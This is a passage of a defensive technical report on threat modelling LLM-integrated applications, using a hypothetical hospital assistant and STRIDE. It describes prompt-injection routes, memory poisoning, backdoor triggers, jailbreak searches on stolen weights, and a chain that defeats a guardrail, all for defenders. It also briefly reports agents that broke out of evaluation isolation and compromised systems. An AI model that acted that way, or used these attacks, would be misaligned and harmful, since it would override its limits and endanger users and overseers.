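# Threat modelling of LLM-integrated applications: prompt injection combined with conventional cyberattacks

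## LLM-integrated applications and the basics of threat modelling

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and extends it one token (a small unit of text) at a time. An LLM-integrated application combines such a model with ordinary code. The model reads inputs and produces outputs, while the code stores data, serves users and often acts on the outputs. Examples include assistants that summarise an inbox, coding tools that run commands and chatbots that look up an order. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, used the term for products such as Bing Chat and the ChatGPT plugins, and warned that companies were shipping them without adequate safeguards.

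Threat modelling is a software security practice that predates LLMs. A team studies a description of a system, works out how somebody could attack it and decides what to do, ideally while the system is still easy to change. LLM-integrated applications make this harder because an attacker can combine text that hijacks the model, attacks on the model itself, and conventional methods such as stealing passwords and intercepting traffic.

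### One request from start to finish

openCHA is an open-source framework for building health chatbots, which Abbasian, Azimi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Conversational health agents*. In one of their demonstrations a user asks whether Patient 5 got enough REM sleep during August 2020. The front end, a web page or phone app, takes the question and passes it to the orchestrator, the code that builds prompts, calls the model and runs the tools the model asks for.

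At this point the model has none of the patient's data. The orchestrator sends it a prompt containing the developers' instructions, a description of the available tools and the question. openCHA's prompt can ask the model to propose three strategies, give the pros and cons of each and pick one. For the sleep question the model picked a plan with two tool calls, one to fetch the REM data and one to analyse it.

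To call a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and inputs as text, and the orchestrator runs the matching code with whatever permissions the developers gave that code. The result goes back into the prompt, and the model either requests another tool or signals that it has enough information. When an intermediate result is too large for a prompt, openCHA stores it and gives the model a key that stands for it. A separate LLM-based module then writes the answer that the user sees.

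Many applications also add text through retrieval and stored memory. In retrieval, the orchestrator searches the web, a mailbox or a document collection and pastes what it finds into the prompt. With stored memory, it saves notes during one session and inserts them in later ones. The context window is all the text the model reads at once. It may contain the developers' instructions, the user's question, a web page written by a stranger and a note saved last month.

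If an LLM application keeps memories between conversations, one malicious document can affect later conversations too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let an untrusted document or website plant instructions in the "Memories" feature. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Such an attack takes effect at what the paper calls the action boundary, the interfaces through which an application opens files, runs commands, uses the network or changes stored data.

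### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Suppose a recruiter's application tells a model to score each CV against a job description, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The developers meant the CV as data, but the model may treat the hidden sentence as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to explain what is different about language models. David C points out that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and that nothing in this process marks some text as instructions and the rest as data.

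Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, a well-understood flaw in websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, into a form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which hold the user's text in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command. They can't prevent prompt injection the same way because an LLM's context window has no such slot.

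Developers mark up the context window with delimiters around outside text and role tags that label each passage as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Model makers train their models to give each role a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much those tags affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the wording never varied, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning with correct tags, 83% without any tags, and 85% when the whole conversation sat under a user tag. The tags made almost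 no difference because the model was identifying the source of a passage by its style.

That detailed analysis covered one open model, but the same paper reports similar results on others. It also reports that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

Transformers, the networks behind current LLMs, convert all text into vectors in one shared space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such an architecture unless something enforces a separation between control and data. The theorem does not estimate how often attacks will succeed, and it does not rule out designs that enforce this separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of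 Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidate designs, including typed regions of context and external policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action. It describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard boundary.

A rule against obeying any instruction in retrieved text would not solve the problem either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that agents often need to take up new instructions while they work, for instance from the description of a tool they have just been given. An application therefore has to follow some of the instructions it finds and ignore others, and the model is bad at telling which are which. For this reason, David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using the program's authority for them.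 David C doubts that an LLM can be fixed the way an ordinary confused deputy can, and advises developers to plan for the remaining risk.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means placing attacker-written instructions in the context window. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. In the indirect form, which Greshake and colleagues introduced, the attacker plants them in content that the application will fetch. The user becomes the victim, and the attacker never needs to interact with the application directly.

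Greshake and colleagues classified indirect injections by how the text is delivered. An attacker can deliver it passively, by leaving it on a web page or in a code repository for a search to retrieve, send it in an email that an assistant will process, or trick a user into pasting it. Attackers can also conceal the text, for example in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. Passive delivery scales well because, as Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) note in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

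A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. Many writers use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, but Brodt and colleagues distinguish the two. In their usage, an injection gets the attacker's text into the context window, while a jailbreak gets the model past a refusal. One message may do both, but the attacker needs no jailbreak if the injected instruction is for a task the application routinely performs, such as sending an email or looking up a record. A defender who tests only whether a model refuses harmful requests will miss such cases.

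The phrase "AI cyberattack" can mean an attack that uses AI as a tool or an attack on an application that contains it. In the first kind, criminals use language models to write phishing emails or search for flaws in software, and their victims may not use AI at all. In the second, which is the subject here, the attacker exploits the fact that the target contains a language model. For example, a fake invoice written by a chatbot is the first kind, while an invoice with hidden text for the assistant that will summarise it is the second, even if a person wrote every word. Defenders also use models as tools. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes one that drafts threat models for LLM-integrated applications.

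Some cases fit neither description. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions an incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally, with reduced safeguards, broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper's own case studies concern outside attackers, but it argues that limits at the action boundary should hold whatever prompted the forbidden action.

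### Threat modelling in four questions

In security, a threat is something that could go wrong through someone's deliberate action. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* gives the example of an interface that lets anyone connect and run commands without logging in. Threat modelling aims to identify such threats, while risk management assesses how likely and how damaging they are, although the two overlap in practice.

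Most current methods follow four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. The first is "What are we working on?" Shostack (2024) defends this wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, arguing that changing "working on" to "building" would lead a team to analyse the entire product, including finished parts that are expensive to alter.

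The second question is "What can go wrong?", which is plain enough for executives and engineers to answer together. Teams that want more structure can use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, or a kill chain, which divides an attack into stages. The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" Besides applying a technical fix, a team can remove the feature, transfer the risk to somebody else or accept it. Because prompt injection is hard to prevent, owners of LLM-integrated applications will often accept some of the risk.

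The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* changes "good" to "good enough". Shostack thinks this makes sense for beginners, but worries that it draws attention away from whether the work brings benefits over the years. Either version is hard to answer for LLM-integrated applications. Jedrzejewski and colleagues found no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model, and they describe existing tools as not adapted to LLM-specific threats.

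Teams usually answer the first question with a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines its four kinds of element. A process receives data and changes or redirects it, as a web service does. A data store keeps data, permanently or temporarily. An external entity is anything outside the team's direct control, such as a user or another company's service. A data flow is the movement of data between these elements. The team also draws trust boundaries, which are lines where data passes between parts with different levels of trust. An attacker's input usually has to cross one of these boundaries, so analysts focus on the flows that cross them.

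### The hospital assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, drew such a diagram for an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. They based it on openCHA. The system exists only as a design, but developers keep building similar systems. *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, for instance, presents an assistant with three specialist sub-agents that work on medical records and data from wearable devices.

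The design has five main components:

- The web application is the user interface. It takes questions in natural language and returns the answers.
- The healthcare platform holds the patient records in a database and supplies them to the web application and the orchestrator.
- The orchestrator has three parts. The task executor processes each query, fetches patient data and calls outside services. The task planner breaks the query into tasks and exchanges prompts and responses with the model. The data pipeline stores what accumulates on the way: user prompts, intermediate results and data about outside sources.
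- The external resources are a translator, a medical knowledge base and a set of analysis models. The task executor reaches each of them over the network.
- The language model component contains the model, a process that installs new versions from a third party's repository, a store for those versions, and a monitoring process with its logs.

A question in Spanish would thus travel from the web application to the task executor, to the translator and back, and then to the task planner with the patient's data before reaching the model. The full diagram has five external entities, seven processes, four data stores and thirty-three data flows, divided by eight trust boundaries.

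| Trust boundary | What lies inside | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Patient or doctor | Questions and requests to the web application |
| Healthcare platform | Platform and patient database | Data requests from the web application and task executor |
| External resources | Translator, knowledge base, analysis models | Exchanges with the orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | Task executor, task planner, data pipeline | Exchanges with the model, the web application, the platform and external resources |
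| LLM interaction | The model | Everything the model reads and outputs |
| External communication | Third-party model repository | New model versions |
| Model management | Installation process and model store | Data from the repository or the model |
| Logging and metrics | Monitoring process and log store | Performance data and logs from the model |

Several choices in the diagram affect which threats an analyst finds. openCHA treats healthcare platforms as outside sources, while Nagaraja and Bahsi moved the platform inside the system because it holds the patient records. They also assumed the hospital runs a ready-made model on its own machines. If the hospital had instead called a provider's model over the internet, they would have drawn the model as an external entity, with impersonation and missing accountability as the main concerns. They decided against drawing the model as a data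 store because the checklist for data stores omits two threats that matter here: somebody posing as a legitimate source of prompts, and the model gaining privileges it should not have.

The 2025 design excluded fine-tuning, which is further training on an organisation's own data, and treated poisoned training data as a matter for the supplier's contract. Nagaraja and Bahsi dropped the restriction on fine-tuning in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), where the model may be fine-tuned and may belong to the hospital or a third party.

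The method assumes that data flows inside a boundary can be trusted, which suits a language model badly. The data pipeline sits inside the orchestrator's boundary but stores material that originated outside it. If a poisoned article from the knowledge base ends up in the pipeline, its text can later reach the task planner without crossing another boundary.

### What a list of threats leaves out

Nagaraja and Bahsi went through the diagram element by element and produced a long table of threats, such as traffic interception for a data flow, indirect prompt injection for the model and log manipulation for the user. Their follow-up paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, criticises this kind of result, including their own. It argues that threats found one component at a time are "usually abstract and vague" (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), with nothing to show how any of them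 leads to patient harm. This makes their likelihood and impact hard to judge.

The missing information is often the order of an attack's steps. An attacker who wants to inject text through the knowledge base may first have to break into it or tamper with the connection to it. Some attacks on the model require knowing its internal parameters, and Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that an attacker may need an ordinary break-in to get them. A table can list both steps in different rows without recording that one makes the other possible.

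Looking at the whole system at once also has a drawback. Shostack describes practitioners preoccupied with "compositional threats", those that appear only when the parts are considered together. As they look at ever larger views of a system, development teams can act on less and less of their analysis. Shostack recommends that each team deal with the part it is working on and, ideally, collaborate on the rest. In the hospital, though, the people who maintain the knowledge base connection and the people who guard the patient records could each complete a careful list, and both lists might still omit the route from the knowledge base connection to the records.

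## Conventional, model and conversational attacks, and how each enables the others

An attacker who wants to get from the knowledge base connection to the patient records may have to combine several kinds of attack. Nagaraja and Bahsi sort the threats to their hospital assistant into three classes:

- Conventional attacks target the infrastructure and core components of the system. Examples include intercepting traffic between a patient's browser and the web application, logging in with stolen credentials and flooding a server with requests.
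- Model attacks, which they call adversarial threats, target the machine learning models themselves. An attacker might corrupt a model's training data, or query a model so many times that the answers are enough to build a copy.
- Conversational attacks target the interactions through which user input and external sources reach the language model. Prompt injection, direct or indirect, belongs here, and so do jailbreaks.

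Nagaraja and Bahsi added the conversational class to separate prompt injection from the older field of attacks on machine learning. In its taxonomy, the US standards agency NIST (2025) instead treats prompt injection as an attack on machine learning, alongside poisoning, and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. A team using only NIST's taxonomy would therefore need a second one to record a stolen password that made an injection possible.

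A weakness of the three-class scheme is that one attack can fit two classes, because the scheme defines conventional and model attacks by their target but conversational attacks by their route into the system.

### Attacks on the model and the access they need

Model attacks differ a good deal in what the attacker must already have. The table lists the attacks that Nagaraja and Bahsi consider and the access that NIST says each requires.

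| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds or alters training samples | Part of the training data |
| Model poisoning | Builds hidden behaviour into the model's parameters | The parameters, for instance as the model's supplier |
| Replacement | Swaps the deployed model for another one | The model store or the update channel |
| Extraction | Copies the parameters or imitates the model's behaviour | Many queries, or the stored files |
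| Training data extraction | Recovers exact text from the training data | Queries |
| Inversion | Infers facts about people in the training data | Queries |
| Membership inference | Tests whether a particular record was in the training data | Queries, preferably with confidence scores |

Security researchers also classify these attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to send it queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

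Developers collect much of a large model's training data from the web, which makes the data easier to poison. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and NIST points out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. The poisoned samples can be a fairly small share of the total. They may damage the answers to one kind of query or create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

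Nagaraja and Bahsi give three conditions that must all hold for an attacker to poison the hospital's model: the attacker can reach the training data or pipeline, retraining or fine-tuning is scheduled, and the filtering of new data is weak. These conditions cover an intruder who corrupts the hospital's own training, but not a model that was already poisoned when the hospital downloaded it. Such a model can do harm even if the hospital never retrains it, and later training may not remove the poisoning. NIST cites research in which backdoors in ready-made models survived fine-tuning by the new owner and even additional safety training.

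To replace the model, an attacker needs write access to the model files or control of the channel that delivers updates. The attack also requires that nobody checks a digital signature or version record before the model goes live. A careful attacker would choose a substitute that behaves like the original on most inputs and misbehaves only in certain clinical situations, so it could easily pass routine testing.

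Nagaraja and Bahsi group extraction with poisoning and replacement under "model tampering", which is a little odd because extraction doesn't change the hospital's model. It gives the attacker a copy to study in private.

Training data extraction, inversion and membership inference are attacks on the people in the training data. They depend on the model having memorised something about those people, and they are easier when the hospital doesn't limit queries or filter answers. Membership inference can disclose sensitive facts without revealing any text. For example, if a clinic had trained a model only on its HIV patients, learning that somebody's record was in the training set would disclose the diagnosis. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method of membership inference, which is to build "shadow models" that imitate the target and then use confidence scores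 to spot records that the target fits suspiciously well. A service that returns only text gives the attacker less information than one that also returns probabilities.

None of these three attacks can recover hospital records from a model that was not trained on them. An attacker can still get such a model to repeat a record in its context window, but that is a conversational attack.

### From a break-in to an injection

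One successful step can change what an attacker can do next. Banerjee and colleagues start with a remote attacker who can only send queries. If a crafted query gives that attacker control over a database or a scheduler, they become a privileged attacker and can carry out attacks that were not possible before.

In the hospital, an attacker who wants to inject a prompt directly has to control what enters the prompt. Nagaraja and Bahsi list five ways to do so, any of which is enough: steal a user's login, infect a user's device, misuse a legitimate account, steal an API key (a password that one program uses to call another), or intercept the traffic. A malicious patient with a valid account therefore needs no conventional attack. But a stolen account can give an attacker more access. If the application shows doctors more records than it shows patients, an attacker who injects text through a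 doctor's session can reach those records too.

An attacker who intercepts traffic between a patient and the model could change "acetaminophen" to "ibuprofen" in the patient's question. This is conventional tampering, and the model correctly answers the altered question. If the attacker also adds a sentence telling the model to disregard the patient's allergies, the conventional attack delivers a conversational one.

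An attacker can also inject text through session fixation, by planting a session identifier that the application later accepts as the victim's. The orchestrator stores the conversation's memory under that identifier, so the attacker can add text to the memory that the model will use in its next answer to the victim.

To carry out an indirect injection, an attacker can break into a source that the application consults. The hospital's translator is a good target because it rewrites every question that isn't in English, and the task planner will receive anything a tampered translation adds as part of the patient's question. An attacker could also break into the knowledge base, compromise a plugin or impersonate one of the agents that supply data. Sometimes no break-in is needed, because anybody can edit some of the public sources that applications retrieve.

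In one of the chains in *Cascade*, a conversational attack enables a conventional one, which then enables another conversational one. The chain uses a publicly disclosed flaw (CVE-2024-8309) in LangChain, a popular framework for building LLM-integrated applications. The flaw let a crafted prompt cause an SQL injection. An attacker with only chat access could use it to alter the application's database, and the model would later retrieve the altered entries and repeat them to other users.

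### From stolen weights to a jailbreak

A breach of the hospital's servers could expose the model's weights. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the model's answer and search automatically for a string of text that makes the model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Banerjee and colleagues ran such a search on a set of harmful requests and found working strings for 41 of them (about 80%). The average search took 123 minutes on a machine with four GPUs.

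The value of the breach depends on the model. The hospital in Nagaraja and Bahsi's design uses a ready-made model, and if its developer has published the weights, an attacker doesn't need to steal them. Banerjee and colleagues note that even when the weights are secret, strings found on a public model sometimes work on a proprietary one. The breach is most valuable when the hospital has fine-tuned the model privately, because no public copy then behaves in quite the same way.

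Conventional attacks can also remove the defences that protect a model from jailbreaks. *Cascade* mainly demonstrates this on an application with two such defences. One component paraphrases each request, which tends to break a carefully constructed jailbreak. The other is a guardrail, a second model that checks whether each request is safe. Banerjee and colleagues would exploit a software flaw to crash the paraphrasing component, relying on many applications to treat it as optional and carry on without it. They would then use Rowhammer, a hardware attack that flips bits in memory, to corrupt the guardrail's copy of the request, so that the guardrail approves a garbled version while the model receives the original.

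The paper estimates that the chain succeeds between 57% and 77% of the time, depending on which bits the attacker flips. This estimate is the product of three rates: the chance of flipping the bit (taken from earlier hardware studies), the chance of fooling the guardrail, and the chance that the jailbreak works. It is weaker evidence than a count of complete attacks, because it assumes the steps don't affect each other. The attacker would also have to run programs on the same physical machine as the guardrail. Still, the attack shows that testing only the guardrail's judgement would miss it, because the guardrail may correctly judge the wrong text.

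### From a poisoned model to an effective prompt

A backdoor can make an otherwise ineffective prompt work as an attack. NIST describes poisoning a model during training so that a chosen word or phrase acts as a universal jailbreak. The phrase means nothing to anyone else, so a filter built to detect the usual jailbreaks has no basis for blocking it. The attacker does the hard part months earlier and afterwards only needs to get the phrase into the context window.

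Nagaraja and Bahsi also consider backdoors triggered by a patient attribute instead of by the attacker. An ordinary patient with that attribute would set off the harmful behaviour by asking an ordinary question, so the attack would involve no conversational step.

### From a prompt to code

In the attacks described so far, the injected prompt is the last step or close to it. It can also come first and lead to a conventional attack. This happens when an application passes the model's output to something that executes it, such as a browser, a database or a Python interpreter, without treating that output as untrusted.

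In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to deliver a malicious script to its visitors. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes a prompt that made the DeepSeek chatbot include a script in its answer. The user's browser ran the script, which in this demonstration read the user's login token. Websites have long filtered user input to prevent such attacks, but an input filter misses a script that first appears in the model's output. If the prompt were inside a document, the victim would trigger the attack just by asking the chatbot about it. The token would give the attacker a stolen session, which is one of the preconditions for injecting more prompts.

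Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building LLM-integrated applications, is a more serious case. Its CSV Agent answers questions about tables of data by having the model write a Python script, which the server then runs. The security company Rapid7 lists a flaw in this component, CVE-2026-41264, caused by running the script without a proper sandbox (an enclosure that keeps code away from the rest of the machine). Anyone able to send prompts to such an application might get the model to write a script that took over the server. The developers fixed the flaw in version 3.1.0.

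Dre Cura of TrendAI Research then found another vulnerability. Version 3.1.1 had a validator that compared each script with a blocklist before running it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026), an entry in its database of software flaws, explains that an injected prompt could make the model write a malicious script that passed the validator and then ran without a sandbox. The attacker needed no login and gained all the rights of the account that ran the server. GitLab lists the severity as 9 out of 10. Version 3.1.3 fixes the flaw.

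The advisories identify different causes. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), from the programme that reported the flaw to Flowise, attributes it to untrusted data that was not sufficiently sanitised before it went into the prompt. GitLab classifies the flaw as code injection, which points to the server running code it should not have trusted. Both descriptions are accurate, but GitLab's is more useful to a developer because engineers have decades of experience in confining code, whereas nobody knows how to sanitise a prompt so thoroughly that a model will never write a malicious script.

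### Cases that strain the classes

It helps to label each step of an attack separately. Flowise is then a conversational attack that leads to a conventional one. Nagaraja and Bahsi instead give each threat a single label, and some of the results are hard to defend. They label unsafe handling of the model's output "adversarial", as though it were a model attack, although the fault lies in the web application and would be just as serious with a perfect model. They also put overloading the model with work and exhausting its resources through demanding prompts in different classes, although an attacker might do both with the same message.

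A poisoned document in a retrieval system is also hard to classify, partly because "poisoned" suggests an attack on training data. NIST distinguishes control of training data from control of the resources a model reads while running, and it counts the latter as indirect prompt injection. Deleting the document ends its influence, unless the application has copied it into a stored memory, whereas deleting a poisoned training sample does not change a model that has already learned from it. If the hospital later fine-tuned its model on the knowledge base, a planted article would also become poisoned training data.

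A planted document might contain only a false dosage and no instructions. Banerjee and colleagues count planted falsehoods as indirect prompt injection, though the term normally refers to instructions. Planted falsehoods do fit the wider class of conversational attacks, since they work through what the model reads. The distinction matters to defenders because a detector that looks for hidden commands will not flag a false number.

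Leakage through a shared cache is better classed as conventional than as a model attack, because the failure is one of isolation between users, and fixing it falls to the people who run the servers. Inference servers save time by keeping some of their work and reusing it, and Nagaraja and Bahsi describe two ways this can go wrong. A server may store finished answers in a common pool and give one user's answer to another because it failed to check whose it was. Or several customers may share the model's key-value cache, which holds intermediate calculations on text the model has already read, and an attacker may send probing queries to work out what somebody else asked. The second kind, which they illustrate with an attack named PromptPeek, involves both the model's internals and a series of prompts, but the attacker neither changes the model nor gives it instructions, and the leaked text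 comes from another user's session, not from the training data.

Banerjee and colleagues also hid a malicious Python package in a model they distributed through Hugging Face. When someone used the model, the package sent their queries to an outside server. The package was ordinary malware, and inspecting the model's weights would not have revealed it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection can seem like the newest type of injection attack because a prompt can result in a database command or a script. Brodt and colleagues compare it with three established types, including script injection and shell injection. Script injection here means getting a language interpreter, such as a browser's, to run an attacker's code, and shell injection means passing an attacker's command to the operating system.

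| | SQL injection | Script injection | Shell injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | No separation of query code and data | No separation of program code and data | No separation of commands and arguments | No separation of instructions and input |
| What executes the attack | Database engine | Language interpreter | Operating system shell | Language model |
| Same result every time? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
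| Reach | The database | The application | The operating system | The application, with its permissions and tools |

The root causes of prompt injection and SQL injection look almost identical, and NIST calls the underlying flaws similar. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepts the resemblance but considers the comparison dangerous, because it suggests that prompt injection has a fix like the parameterised query. David C especially distrusts filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

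SQL injection took a long time to bring under control, even though a fix was available. By David C's account, the attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after their discovery, when many websites were already built around databases and few owners had protected them. Safer defaults made the attacks rare only after another decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their applications.

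A fragment of SQL that fails against a website will keep failing as long as the website stays the same. An injected prompt may fail nineteen times and work on the twentieth, so a handful of failed tests is weak evidence that an application is safe. This unpredictability also hinders attackers. David C expects most of them to need several tries to refine an injection, and recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

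Brodt and colleagues put more weight on reach. They argue that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection understates the danger, and that script injection is a closer match because it also runs with the application's own privileges. This is partly persuasive, but the table understates the danger of SQL injection, which David C notes sometimes lets an attacker run code on the database server. The reach of prompt injection also varies greatly. An attacker who controls a model that only summarises text can mislead the person reading the summary, while one who controls a model that can run shell commands may take over the whole machine. As a rule of thumb, David C suggests imagining that the attacker can use the model's tools directly and planning for the worst outcome.

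Even developers who know SQL injection well can overlook the risk of letting a model write database queries. Parameterised queries protect only commands that a developer has fixed in advance. If the model writes the whole command, an injected prompt can change the command itself, and the database will run the resulting well-formed query. Giving the application a database account that can read only the current patient's records still works as a precaution.

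## Applying STRIDE to a system that contains a language model

STRIDE is a checklist for working out what can go wrong with a design. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote it at Microsoft in 1999. In the per-element method, an analyst checks each element of a data flow diagram against only the threat types that apply to that kind of element. Nagaraja and Bahsi used this method on the hospital assistant, pairing element types with threat types as follows.

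| Threat type | What the attacker does | Entity | Flow | Store | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another user, program or source | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without authority | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can then prove | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information disclosure | Reads data they should not see | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
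| Denial of service | Makes something slow or unavailable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights they should not have | No | No | No | Yes |

The pairings mostly follow from what each kind of element can do. A data flow has no identity to fake and no privileges to raise, so spoofing and elevation of privilege don't apply. A process acts, handles data and holds permissions, so all six types apply. Repudiation applies to a data store because the store may hold the logs that prove who did what. Only two types apply to an external entity because the team can't repair it and can only check who it is and record what it did.

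The 49 elements of the hospital diagram produce 167 pairings of an element with a threat type, 99 of them from the 33 flows. Nagaraja and Bahsi reduced the work by concentrating on the flows that cross a trust boundary, because they assumed the rest were secure. They chose STRIDE-per-element over STRIDE-per-interaction, which examines exchanges between elements, because the per-element method ties each threat to a component that somebody maintains.

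### One element of each kind

Nagaraja and Bahsi worked through four elements in detail. The external entity was the user, who may be a patient or a doctor. Their spoofing threats were attackers who log in with a stolen password, infect the user's device or try passwords leaked from other sites. Their repudiation threats were actions that nobody can trace, such as an unauthorised prescription or a change to a patient's record by someone who then deletes the log entry. They also put staff who steal data under repudiation. Data theft is a disclosure threat, but the method has no disclosure threats for external entities, so they seem to have used the nearest category.

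The data flow ran from the user to the web application. Its tampering threats include prompt injection and older attacks that alter or replay traffic. An attacker might write the injected text as role-play, refine it with an optimisation algorithm, disguise it with an encoding or put it in request parameters. Under information disclosure, Nagaraja and Bahsi listed eavesdropping on unencrypted traffic and a model that repeats sensitive training data. The second threat doesn't belong to the flow, because encrypting the connection wouldn't prevent it. It also fits this design poorly, because the model never trained on the hospital's patient data. The denial of service threat is a flood of queries that keeps doctors from getting advice.

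For the data store, Nagaraja and Bahsi chose the data pipeline, where the orchestrator keeps prompts and intermediate results. An attacker could alter patient data there, insert false metadata, erase the record of having done so, read unencrypted entries or slow the store down with complex queries. Most of these threats would apply to any hospital database, but the pipeline's contents later enter prompts, so someone who can write to it can plant instructions as well as false values. The metadata injection that Nagaraja and Bahsi described is similar, but the harm they had in mind was a misdiagnosis caused by bad data, not a hijacked model.

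The process was the model itself, and here all six types produced something:

- Spoofing: an attacker delivers a fake model update, or impersonates the task planner because the two components don't authenticate each other.
- Tampering: an attacker injects a prompt directly, or indirectly through a source such as the knowledge base.
- Repudiation: an attacker edits the model's logs to hide a malicious prompt, or denies having sent it.
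- Information disclosure: the model reveals patient data, or the patient portal runs a script contained in the model's answer.
- Denial of service: an attacker sends too many queries, or a few very demanding ones.
- Elevation of privilege: weak access controls or a poorly protected API key let an attacker change the model's parameters or reach sensitive data.

The elevation entry describes a failure of ordinary access control and leaves out the confused deputy, which can occur even when access control works. Nagaraja and Bahsi's catalogue includes a suitable threat, which they call excessive agency, but an analyst looking only for broken permissions would miss it.

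### Two places for prompt injection, and who must fix it

Prompt injection appears twice, as tampering with the data flow from the user and as tampering with the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi think this is useful because each position suggests a different fix. The security team can filter text on its way into the web application, and the data scientists can fine-tune the model to reject malicious prompts. In many organisations these teams work separately, and each could easily assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

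The point about responsibility is good, but the division of labour has gaps. A filter between the user and the web application cannot check articles from the knowledge base, because they reach the orchestrator by another flow. For the same reason, the threat model should list prompt injection on every flow that brings outside text towards the model, including the translator's replies. Fine-tuning was also outside the scope of the design. If the hospital runs the model as supplied, its data scientists can test it and perhaps choose a different one, but changing how it responds to malicious prompts is the supplier's job.

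Neither filters nor training involves the orchestrator's developers, who decide which tools the model can call and with what permissions. Filters and training make an injection less likely to succeed, while permissions limit the damage when one does. Even a careful per-element analysis can assign work on prompt injection to two teams and overlook the third. Analysts can fix this within STRIDE by recording the threat a third time, as elevation of privilege in the task executor.

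### Drawing the model as a process, a store or an entity

The shape that represents the model determines which threats the analyst considers. The model could be drawn as a data store, because it is a large file of numbers, or as a process, because it transforms inputs into outputs. If another company runs it, it could also be drawn as an external entity, because it is outside the team's control.

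Nagaraja and Bahsi drew the language model as a process because it takes an active part in planning and the hospital controls how it runs. Drawing it as a data store would have removed spoofing and elevation of privilege from the analysis, though the analyst would still have considered tampering with the weights.

Drawing the model as an external entity would have removed tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege from its list of threats. The remaining two types, spoofing and repudiation, do suit a model that the hospital reaches over the internet. An attacker might steal the API key or redirect the connection to a fake service that answers in the provider's name, and poor logs might make it impossible to establish what the real service returned. The flow to the provider would still get its own tampering threats. But in an ordinary indirect injection,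 the orchestrator itself sends the malicious text and the connection delivers it unchanged, so nobody tampers with that flow.

This is the most dangerous of the three choices because the definitions recommend it. A team that follows the rule about control will draw a provider's model as an entity and lose the entry for prompt injection in the model, even though prompt injection works equally well on a rented model. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), a checklist for the language model parts of a system, lists the same threats whether the caller or a provider runs the model. A team can get much the same result in STRIDE by drawing the provider's model as a process inside its own boundary and noting separately which fixes only the provider can make.

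The hospital diagram already has this problem on a smaller scale. Its external resources include a set of AI and analysis models, which Nagaraja and Bahsi drew as an entity. An attacker who corrupted one of these models could send a false result to the assistant, but the per-element table allows only spoofing and repudiation for entities. The analyst has to identify any other threat when analysing the flow that carries the result.

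### Filling the categories from OWASP and ATLAS

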